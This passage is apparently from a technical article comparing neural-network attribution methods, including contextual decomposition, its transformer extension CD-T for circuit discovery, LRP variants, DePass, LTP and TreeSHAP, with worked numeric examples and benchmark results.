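| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
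| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out (replace a word with zeros) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier LSTM method) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × word vector | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

For single words, contextual decomposition was only slightly better than Integrated Gradients on SST, and it did worse than cell decomposition on Yelp. Its advantage over Integrated Gradients was larger for phrases. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87 percent of the positive phrases.

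The Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" is among the most positive words in the logistic regression. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues found the same pattern across Yelp phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment.

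Contextual decomposition also scored the interaction between negating words and the phrases they negate. The scores differed clearly between phrases such as "isn't a bad film", where negation makes the sentiment positive, and "isn't very interesting", where it makes the sentiment negative. Leave-one-out, the only other method in the comparison that can score interactions, produced many scores near zero for both kinds of phrase.

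These tests favour a method that gives a phrase the sentiment it would have on its own. A negative score for "favorite" may be correct if it describes the word's effect in that sentence. In the SHAP example, "good" scored 2 alone but only 0.33 as part of "not very good". People will prefer contextual decomposition if they want to see the parts before they combine, and SHAP if they want to divide the final output among the words.

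In a later and less favourable comparison, *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained their own LSTM on SST. Contextual decomposition had a correlation of 0.62 with the logistic-regression coefficients and 0.47 with the human phrase labels. Running the model on the phrase alone gave higher correlations of 0.68 and 0.56. On a task of identifying relations between people and organisations, contextual decomposition did better, with a word correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.58 for the phrase alone. For an LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone is therefore a reasonable first step, since it takes one ordinary run and no special rules.

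### Rules for convolutional networks

Singh and colleagues first extended the LSTM rules to convolutional networks with few changes. This worked poorly on large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The resulting heat maps were noisy, and some scores became implausibly large in areas that should not have affected the prediction. They therefore changed how the method handles biases and ReLUs, and arrived at these rules:

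- **Convolutional and fully connected layers.** Multiply β and γ by the weights separately, then divide the bias in proportion to the absolute sizes of the results. If Wβ = 3, Wγ = −1 and the bias is 0.4, β receives 0.3 of the bias and γ receives 0.1. The new values are 3.3 and −0.9.
- **Max-pooling layers**, which keep the largest value in each neighbourhood. Find the position that wins in the ordinary run and take both parts from there. A position with β = 2 and γ = 1 beats one with β = 4 and γ = −3, because 3 is larger than 1, so the new β is 2.
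- **ReLUs.** Apply the function to β alone and assign the rest of the output to γ.

In a network without biases or max-pooling, these rules make every layer treat β as it would an ordinary input, so the final β is the network's output for an image in which everything outside the chosen patch is zero. In a real network, the rest of the image can change β only through how the biases are divided and which positions max-pooling selects. The method therefore uses zero in place of missing pixels even though nobody masks the image, and the usual doubts about whether zero is a neutral value apply.

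### Building a tree of phrases

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of adjacent words, too many to read through. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), also by Singh and colleagues, selects a small set and arranges it as a tree:

1. Score every word separately and put the words in a queue, ordered by score.
2. Move the top group from the queue to the tree, along with any others that score nearly as high.
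3. Extend each group just added by one adjacent word, and score the longer phrase.
4. Put the longer phrase in the queue, ranked by how much its score differs from that of the group it extends.
5. Repeat until the tree covers all the words.

Suppose "not very good" and its parts have the following scores. Positive numbers mean positive sentiment, and the queue ranks by absolute value.

| Phrase | Score |
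|---|---|
| not | −0.6 |
| very | 0.1 |
| good | 1.0 |
| very good | 1.8 |
| not very good | −2.0 |

"Good" has the largest score and enters the tree first. Adding "very" changes the score by 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 for "not" by itself, so "very good" comes next. Adding "not" then changes the score by −3.8, and the full phrase completes the tree. The tree omits "not very" because ACD never extended "not" or "very" on its own.

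For images, ACD works with patches instead of phrases and extends each patch by adding neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet photographs, it starts from larger blocks of pixels to save computation. The algorithm needs only a score for each group of features, so it can also run on scores from other methods. But it adds one neighbour at a time, so it can pair "not" with a distant "good" only by including all the words between them.

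Singh and colleagues used a tree to examine a film review that their LSTM had wrongly classified as positive. The model scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, saying the cast could not lift the film "out of the ordinary", as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, which suggests that the model had learned a wrong interaction between them. For a photograph of a hockey player, an image network scored the label "puck" clearly above the alternatives only after the patches for the puck and the player's skates merged. Both explanations are plausible, but Singh and colleagues did not test either by changing the review or removing the skates.

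"Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions" tests how stable ACD's trees are under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to change the model's prediction. On handwritten digits, the order in which pixels joined the tree before an attack had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.76 with the order afterward. For trees built from occlusion scores (the drop in output when a patch is set to zero), the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.26. The paper presents this as evidence that ACD finds fundamental features of an image and ignores noise. But the attacks succeeded because the network responded to that noise, so an explanation that stays much the same may be missing what changed the prediction.

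### Why an exact sum does not settle the split

β and γ add up to the network's output by construction, so the sum cannot reveal whether the division between them is right. A rule that gave the phrase half of every value would pass the same check. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured the error of the sum at the logits and found it to be below one part in 100,000. They point out that this figure misses a different error, which is wrongly dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

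Other attribution methods allow the same freedom. Sarpong and Commey note that integrating gradients along any smooth path from a reference to the input gives scores with the same total, but the individual scores depend on the path.

In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) provide a way to compare such rules. They prove that, under modest assumptions, a function's output can be divided in only one way into the effects of single features and "synergies", the pure joint effects of groups of features. Attribution methods differ in how they distribute the synergies. The theory excludes methods that use a model's internal values, but it applies to a single neuron with two inputs.

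For the ReLU with β = 1 and γ = −2, the phrase alone gives 1, the rest alone gives 0, and both together give 0. The synergy is therefore 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, and each rule assigns it differently.

| Treatment of the synergy | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Divide it equally (averaging rule) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Assign it to the rest (Singh and colleagues) | 1 | −1 |
| Assign it to the phrase | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a reasonable way to assign the synergy. Assigning it to the rest shows what the phrase does alone, while assigning it to the phrase shows what difference the phrase makes when everything else is present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers have to choose a method according to their goal. That choice is harder for contextual decomposition than for a single neuron, because the LSTM rules mix these treatments. Murdoch and colleagues divide joint effects equally inside tanh, but assign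 them to γ when multiplying gates.

The treatment of the gates can matter a great deal in long sentences. Suppose that, at each of the ten words after "good", the forget gate is 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from the bias, 0.05 from "good" and 0.35 from the other words. The LSTM's memory keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of what "good" put there. But β is multiplied by only 0.55 at each word, so it falls to 0.3 percent of its original value, apart from anything that "good" adds through later updates. Nearly all the surviving information about "good" then counts as γ.

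Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object to this rule for a similar reason. When a language model predicts a verb, the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, but the words in between determine when the model needs that information. Assigning every product of the two to γ discards part of the subject's contribution, while assigning every product to β would overstate it. They keep a product in β if the phrase supplies the content and other words supply the gate, and assign it to γ in the reverse case. In the example above, β would keep the full 35 percent.

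They also tested the effect of always putting the bias first. Using the same LSTM language model and simple sentences each time, they measured how often the subject's β favoured the correct verb form when β excluded all interactions with the biases. For singular subjects, it did so 7.7 percent of the time when the bias came first in every order, and 69.7 percent when they averaged over all the orders. For plural subjects, the figures were 65.7 and 100 percent.

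Their main conclusion held under both rules. Singular verbs depended on the biases much more than plural verbs did, which suggests that the model defaults to the singular and predicts the plural only with evidence from the subject. Anyone using the method can likewise run it with two defensible rules and rely only on findings that appear under both. The ranking of phrases may stay the same even when the sizes of their scores change.

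### Dependence on the surrounding words

Jin and colleagues also object that the averaging rule uses γ to calculate β, which is supposed to come only from the phrase. For example, if a phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh, its share of the output is 0.48 when the rest of the input is −2, 0.76 when the rest is 0, and 0.40 when the rest is 2. The same phrase can therefore receive different scores in different sentences, which makes it hard to interpret the difference between a phrase's score and the scores of its parts as a pure interaction between those parts.

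Jin and colleagues propose replacing the words around a phrase with samples from a language model and averaging the phrase's effect over the samples at each non-linear step. With 20 samples of ten neighbouring words, the correlation on the SST LSTM rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for words and from 0.47 to 0.57 for phrases. A version that samples the context but uses ordinary masking instead of decomposition did equally well, so the gain seems to come from the sampling. They acknowledge that their scores describe a phrase's average behaviour across contexts. Such scores are useful for finding general patterns but less suitable for explaining why the model classified a particular sentence as it did.

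Their results also depended heavily on the choice of rules. On the same SST LSTM, the original rules reached a word correlation of 0.62, while the later rules of Singh and colleagues reached only 0.25. On BERT, the later rules did better, with 0.31 against 0.23 for the original ones. Singh and colleagues had reported that their changes made little difference on small models for SST.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Jin and colleagues describe the later rule as applying any activation function to β alone. This makes little sense for a gate's sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, because a phrase that contributes nothing would still get a share of 0.5. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) uses the later rule for ReLUs but refers readers to the original averaging rule for sigmoid and tanh. The figure of 0.25 may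 therefore result more from using a rule on the wrong kind of layer than from the rule itself. It is still a reason to check which rules a piece of software applies to each layer.

### Whether good results can justify a rule

The position of the bias, the undivided output gate and the changes for ImageNet are all rules chosen because they gave better results. This is a weakness if "better" means closer to what people expect. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment on guided backpropagation, an image method that also uses special rules for ReLUs. The method's heat maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random values. A rule chosen because its heat maps look sensible could have the same fault.

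In their 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues reply that an interpretation has to pass "reality checks". Researchers can train a model on simulated data and check whether the explanation matches the process that generated the data, or collect new data and compare the findings with expert knowledge. On this view, researchers may choose rules by their results, as engineers do when they tune a model, provided that the final test is independent of the tuning.

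That is a reasonable standard, but some of the chapter's own checks fall short of it. One is to list the highest-scoring phrases and observe that they are all clearly positive or negative, which mainly tests plausibility. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, also describes validation as a recurring difficulty, since each new method required a new way of evaluating it. A test designed alongside a method may favour the kind of score the method produces.

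Saphra and Lopez provide more independent evidence. They measured the interaction between two words in an LSTM as the length of

β(both words) − β(first word) − β(second word)

divided by the length of β(both words). Among pairs the same distance apart in a sentence, the interaction was generally stronger for words with a closer grammatical connection. Neither the model nor the decomposition rules had used grammatical labels, so this agreement is unlikely to be a result of tuning. It supports the interactions as an average over many sentences, though it does not show that the score for any one phrase is accurate.

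A more direct test is to use the scores to select parts of a network, then check whether those parts can reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports this test for a transformer version of the method. On three standard tasks, the selected parts matched the full model's performance with fewer components than competing methods needed.

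## Extending decomposition to transformers

Most layers of a transformer multiply their input by weights, add a bias and sometimes apply a curved function, so the contextual decomposition rules for image networks already cover them. Attention layers need new rules because they multiply parts of their input together. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues provide these rules in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* and call the method CD-T.

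### Rules for attention

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every word. To update a word, the head multiplies that word's query by the key of each word it can attend to, which gives one attention score per word. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

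CD-T splits this calculation in four steps:

1. Split the queries, keys and values into β and γ, dividing each bias by the rule for image networks.
2. Multiply the relevant part of the query by the relevant part of the key to get the relevant part of the attention score. The rest of the score, including every product of a relevant and an irrelevant part, goes to γ.
3. Apply softmax to the relevant scores alone. The difference between the results and the real weights goes to γ.
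4. Multiply these relevant weights by the relevant parts of the values. This gives the β of the head's output, and subtracting it from the actual output gives γ.

Suppose an attention head is updating "good" in the phrase "not good", and "good" is also the chosen word. Each vector is a single made-up number to keep the arithmetic short. The query is 1.5, with 1 from "good" and 0.5 from the rest. The value at "good" has a negative γ because an earlier layer has already mixed in information from "not".

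| Position | Key (β, γ) | Value (β, γ) | Actual score | Actual weight | Relevant score | Relevant weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0, 2 | 0, −2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.27 |
| good | 1, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.73 |

The head's actual output is 0.82 × (−2) + 0.18 × 1, or −1.45. CD-T gives "good" a β of 0.73 × 1.5, or 1.10, which leaves a γ of −2.55. CD-T computes β as if the head put most of its weight on "good", although the real head put most of it on "not". As with the ReLU rule for image networks, β shows roughly what the chosen word would do by itself, and the word's conflict with "not" appears only in γ.

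Softmax turns even a relevant score of 0 into a positive weight, which is 0.27 for "not" in this example. This does no harm here because the relevant value at "not" is 0.

### From words to attention heads

Hsu and colleagues also start the decomposition from the output of a single attention head, rather than from words, and measure how much of that output reaches the model's answer. They use this to find a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. A circuit usually explains a type of prediction rather than one prediction, so they average the scores over 10 to 100 examples.

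A standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The search for its circuit works backwards from the answer:

1. Take each head's average output on prompts with random names as γ, and the difference between its actual output and that average as β.
2. Carry both parts to the model's output and score the head by what β does there. For IOI, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
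3. Keep the highest-scoring heads and make them the new targets. Score earlier heads by the size of their β at each target divided by the size of γ.
4. Drop any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
5. Repeat until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

The average in the first step plays the same role as the background data in SHAP, so the scores depend on which average is used. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice of average can be subtle and depend on the task.

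Researchers had already mapped a 26-head circuit for IOI by hand in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. When Hsu and colleagues retraced that analysis with CD-T, the first round found the "name movers", heads that copy a name to the output, and the "negative name movers", which work against the right answer. The second round, with the name movers as targets, found the "S-inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The third round missed one hand-mapped head and picked out a different one nearby. Hsu and colleagues chose which word positions to examine by following the earlier analysis, so this rediscovery was not fully automatic.

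The score in the third step ignores signs, so a head that opposes a target ranks as high as one that supports it. This helps the search find heads with negative effects, but a user has to check the direction of each effect separately.

### Agreement with hand-made circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested the automatic search on IOI and two other tasks whose circuits researchers had identified by hand. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In the docstring task, it predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

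They measured agreement by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen head from the hand-made circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. A random ranking would score 50 percent, and CD-T averaged 97 percent over the three tasks. CD-T took seconds. ACDC, which tests components by replacing their signals and rerunning the model, often took hours and agreed with the hand-made circuits no better. EAP, which estimates the effects of such replacements from gradients, was about as fast as CD-T but agreed with the hand-made circuits slightly less well on IOI and greater-than.

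High agreement shows that CD-T can quickly reproduce the conclusions of slow human analysis, but not that those conclusions are correct. In the docstring task, the reference circuit had eight heads, but the researchers who mapped it had noticed that adding three more improved its performance. CD-T's circuit included all three, and the comparison counted them as errors.

A circuit can also closely match a reference circuit and still not work, because omitting one connection barely changes the overlap but can stop the circuit from working. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran circuits while replacing the signals on every other connection with those from an altered prompt. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored one essential connection too low. That connection runs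 from the input to the first feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each word separately).

The alternative is to run the circuit alone, with the outputs of all other heads replaced, and compare it with the full model. In this test, CD-T needed fewer components than competing methods, but the hand-made circuits did better than CD-T's at the same size. Hsu and colleagues also report that their circuits were more faithful than at least 80 percent of random circuits, even when those contained up to about 60 percent of the model's heads.

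A circuit can score well on average and still give many wrong answers. On the docstring task, one CD-T circuit had an average logit margin of 3.24 for the right variable name, close to the full model's 3.66. Yet it chose the right name on only 57 percent of prompts, all of which the full model had answered correctly. The eight-head reference circuit was right on 54 percent, and the eleven-head version on 66 percent.

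*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score. It compared circuits of equal size by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, and by how often they gave the model's answer on new prompts (or, in the greater-than task, any valid later year). Among circuits found by four automatic methods, including ACDC and EAP, the circuit that scored higher on the first measure did worse on the second in 13 to 24 percent of pairs. The choice of replacement signal mattered greatly. For edited versions of the hand-made greater-than circuit, replacing outside signals with zeros gave the worse circuit the higher score in 53 percent of pairs. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave a valid year 26 percentage points less often on average.

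Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement, because it gives the remaining components inputs they would not get in the intact model. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, the preference reversed in 96. However, their test on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so it does not show how the circuit behaves under normal conditions either.

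A model may have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different, but each worked on the inputs used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99 percent of their performance. A head's absence from one CD-T circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. It is safer to repeat the search on different examples and rely on the heads that recur.

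Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. CD-T selects only heads, so its results show which heads suffice but not which connections between them matter.

### What other decomposition methods hold fixed

Several other methods divide a transformer's logit among the input words or the model's components. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them: LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. All three simplify the network by treating some of its values as constants, and they differ mainly in which values they hold constant.

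**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing each value among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a transformer, it treats the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys receive no share. In the "not good" example, it divides the head's output of −1.45 into −1.64 from the value at "not" and +0.18 from the value at "good".

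**AttnLRP** also gives credit to the attention weights. It assigns half of each product to the value and half to the weight, so the two weights in the example receive −0.82 and +0.09. It then passes these amounts back through the softmax by multiplying each attention score by its gradient. The score for "not" receives −0.67 and the score for "good" receives +0.34, and AttnLRP divides each amount equally between the query and the key. The explanation now includes the head's attention to "not". But −0.73 went into the softmax step and only −0.34 came out, so the total is no longer exact.

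ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as constants and traces the output of attention layers back to the input words, but it does not trace the output of feed-forward blocks. If one of these blocks combines "not" and "good" into a negative signal, ALTI-Logit attributes the signal to the block rather than to either word.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the input into one share per word and carries all the shares forward through the network in a single pass, whereas contextual decomposition needs a separate run for each phrase. It freezes the attention weights and the activations of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. It divides each neuron's output among the words by applying softmax to the amounts that the words added to the neuron's input.

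This last rule can give odd results. If "not" adds 1 to a neuron's input and "good" subtracts 1, "not" receives 88 percent of the output and "good" 12 percent, even though "good" made the neuron less active. Words that add nothing also get a share, so if one word in a 300-word review adds 3 and the others add 0, that word receives only 6 percent.

The newest of these methods is **LTP**, described in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026). It starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit and carries it backwards through the network. At an attention head, half of the result comes from the path through the values and a quarter each from the paths through the queries and the keys. These fractions are settings that the user can change, and they don't follow from the network's arithmetic. For the softmax, LTP uses the same approximation as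 AttnLRP.

| Method | Attention weights | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | Recomputed from the relevant part alone | Split by the earlier rules |
| LRP | Constant | Traced back to the words |
| AttnLRP | Receive half the credit, passed on to queries and keys | Traced back to the words |
| ALTI-Logit | Constant | Not traced back |
| DePass | Constant | Activations constant, output divided by softmax |
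| LTP | Traced through queries and keys, with adjustable weight | Traced through two paths, with adjustable weight |

Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP scores equal the gradient times the input in a slightly modified network, where the software treats certain values as constants during the backward pass. Users can therefore compute the scores with ordinary gradient software by changing a few layers. For AttnLRP, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing toolbox.

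### The subject–verb benchmark

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked whether the verb's subject received a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose correctly. "Gradient" scores each token by the size of its gradient. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT because the method would have needed a substantial redesign.

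| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 69% | 78% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT large | – | 56% | 64% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 87% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% | 78% | 58% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 69% | 88% | 28% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 75% | 89% | 28% | 24% |

No method is best on every model. AttnLRP leads clearly on Llama 3, while ALTI-Logit, which simplifies the most, leads on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the architectures have similar components. A good result on one family of models therefore gives a user little reason to trust the method on another.

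The test also assumes that when a model chooses the right verb, it does so because of the subject. This is reasonable for most sentences, but Jumelet and colleagues found that an LSTM defaulted to singular verbs without needing much evidence from the subject. If a transformer does the same, a low score for a singular subject may be correct. Even the best methods placed only about 40 percent of their total positive score on the subject. The rest may be partly error and partly credit for other words the model used.

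Mistakes in the reference labels can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of this benchmark labeled the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones, on a measure based on the subject's rank.

### Deletion tests for DePass and LTP

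Deletion tests do not depend on a linguist's view of which word matters. Hong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and removed the words that DePass ranked highest from factual prompts and IOI sentences. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing the words ranked highest by gradient-based or attention-based methods. When they kept only the top-ranked words, the methods performed about equally well.

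DePass can also help find misleading text in a prompt. A classifier trained on the model's internal values identified a direction associated with untruthful statements, and DePass traced this signal back to individual words. On a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was right 58 percent of the time without extra text and 10 percent with misinformation in the prompt. Masking the words DePass identified raised accuracy to 43 percent, compared with 26 percent for an existing method that applies the classifier to each word directly. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the existing method did better for both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

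Jantsch and colleagues got less favourable results for DePass. They replaced the top-ranked words with zeros and measured the remaining probability of the right answer ("disruption"), then kept only those words and measured it again ("recovery"). The table gives recovery minus disruption, averaged over different numbers of words, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
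|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On film reviews, keeping the words that DePass ranked highest preserved less of the answer's probability than keeping random words did. The softmax rule for neurons may be the cause, because it spreads credit thinly over long texts, but nobody has tested this explanation. The two studies used different models and deleted words differently. Hong and colleagues joined the remaining words into a new prompt, while Jantsch and colleagues left zeros in the gaps, so some of the disagreement may come from the testing method.

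LTP was the best method in all three columns, but the tests left out AttnLRP, the method most similar to it, so they cannot show whether LTP's separate weights for queries, keys and values are an improvement. On the long reading-comprehension texts, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

The results for internal components were mixed. On factual prompts, LTP did better than every other ranking of heads and neurons. On IOI, it scored 86.9, while ranking heads by the size of their output scored 92.9. Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP's scores for 1,024 heads with the effects of replacing each head's output. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. LTP can miss heads that work by suppressing competing answers, because it explains the right answer's logit and not its probability.

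High scores in such tests do not always mean a closer match to the model. LTP scored 123.5 for components on factual prompts, which is possible only because the selected components gave the right answer a higher probability than the full model did. The same thing happens on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of methods for finding circuits, where a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method leads the benchmark with 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the runner-up.

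Their method trains a ranking of components so that the top-ranked ones preserve the model's answers when the rest of the network receives signals from another prompt. It also beat AttnLRP and the other baselines they tuned. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's score has no upper limit, so they also measure how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. For anyone who only needs a compact working circuit, training for that goal now seems more effective than deriving scores from decomposition rules.

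### What frozen attention leaves out

A method that freezes attention explains the output given where the model attended, but not why the model attended there. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which freezes attention, describes the result as an explanation conditioned on the attention pattern that occurred. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image generator, acknowledges the same limit and leaves the causes of the attention pattern to future work.

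The IOI task shows what an explanation misses when attention is frozen. In the example about Mary, John and the apple, replacing the second "John" with a third name makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers. According to the hand-made circuit, the second "John" makes "Mary" more likely largely by changing where the name movers attend. With attention frozen, the explanation shows how the name movers carry "Mary" to the output but not why they attend to "Mary", so the second "John" gets no credit for that effect.

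CD-T has a similar gap, although it does not freeze attention. An S-inhibition head at the last word changes the name movers' query there, not the values at "Mary" or "John". The relevant part of those values is therefore zero, and the fourth rule assigns the whole effect of redirecting attention to γ. CD-T did find the S-inhibition heads, but under its rules their scores can come only from content that the name movers read from the last word. A high CD-T score shows that one head's output reaches another, but a user has to test separately whether the first head redirects the second's attention.

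Freezing attention is still defensible because it keeps the calculation simple and the total exact or nearly exact, and it can give cleaner results. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 with frozen attention. In an image transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* scored 0.71 for locating the relevant object with frozen attention, and 0.62 when it sent gradients through the whole attention block.

The best settings for LTP suggest that the answer depends on what a person wants to score. Jantsch and colleagues varied how LTP divides weight between the paths that carry content and those that control it, which are the queries, keys and feed-forward gates. Results were best with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on content for input words, but only about 20 percent for heads and neurons. Frozen attention may thus be adequate for finding which words supplied the content of an answer, but is a poor choice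 for finding the components that direct the flow of information.

Some newer work tries to explain the attention pattern itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between the model's features and add these explanations to graphs of how information reaches the output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features that make a query match a key. A simpler check is to change the word suspected of redirecting attention, run the model again, and compare the attention weights and the answer with those from the first run.

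## Which models each method can be applied to, and what access it needs

Comparing attention weights before and after a change to the prompt requires a view inside the model. Many users do not have one, so access often narrows the choice of method before quality does. Four levels of access matter, and each also allows the methods of the levels above it in the list:

1. Text answers only. The user can alter the prompt and compare the replies, which is enough for a noisy form of SHAP.
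2. Output scores, meaning logits or probabilities. KernelSHAP and SPEX now need only one model run for each masked input.
3. Weights and activations. Contextual decomposition becomes possible, and so do faster versions of SHAP.
4. Weights and training data. Influence functions need both. Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, also need checkpoints saved along the way.

The type of model matters as well. Except in the last row, the table assumes that the user has the access each method requires.

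| Model | SHAP | Influence functions | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Yes, exact and fast, because TreeSHAP exploits the tree structure | Only with the splits held fixed, because splits have no gradient | No, because there are no network layers to carry β and γ through |
| LSTM | Yes, by masking words | Yes, because the training loss is differentiable | Yes, with the original rules for gates |
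| Convolutional network | Yes, by masking patches or with DeepSHAP | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, with the rules for convolutions, pooling and ReLUs |
| Transformer | Yes, by masking words; attention falls outside DeepSHAP's original rules | Yes, though large models need an approximate Hessian | Yes, with CD-T's rules for attention |
| State-space model | Yes, by masking words | Yes in principle, because the training loss is differentiable | Not with the LSTM rules as they stand; related methods have their own |
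| Closed model behind an interface | Yes, if the user can afford the queries | Only through a substitute model trained on the same data, because the gradients are hidden | No, because the internal values are hidden |

### TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In a decision tree, whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested along the path to that leaf. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* to compute SHAP values without listing every subset of features.

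One example, slightly simplified here, is a tree that scores disease risk. It first tests for a cough. Half of the training rows have no cough and score 0. The tree then tests the other half for fever. Half of those have no fever and score 10, and the rest have a fever and score 90. The average score over all the rows is 25. A patient with both symptoms scores 90, so that patient's SHAP values must add up to 65, the difference between the two.

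When a feature is missing, TreeSHAP sends the patient down both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. If only the fever is known, half of the weight ends at 0 and half at 90, so the score is 45. If only the cough is known, the score is 50. Adding the cough first raises the score by 25, from 25 to 50, and adding it second raises it by 45, from 45 to 90. Its SHAP value is the average of these increases, 35. For fever, the increases are 20 and 40, so the SHAP value is 30.

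TreeSHAP reaches the same numbers one leaf at a time. Each feature on the path to a leaf has two numbers: o is 1 if the patient takes the branch towards that leaf and 0 otherwise, and z is the share of training rows that take it. The leaf then contributes

leaf value × (o − z) × w

to the feature's score. The factor w is an average over subsets of the other features on the path, with Shapley's weights. For each subset, it multiplies together the o of every feature that is present and the z of every feature that is absent. With one other feature, w is simply (o + z)/2 for that feature.

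| Leaf | Value | Cough (o, z) | Fever (o, z) | Contribution to cough | Contribution to fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cough | 0 | 0, 0.5 | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| Cough, no fever | 10 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| Cough and fever | 90 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Total | | | | 35 | 30 |

Subsets of equal size have equal Shapley weights, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each size instead of one for each subset. A leaf at depth D has at most D features and D sizes to update, so the running time is O(TLD²) for T trees with L leaves each, compared with O(TL2^M) for the direct method with M features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

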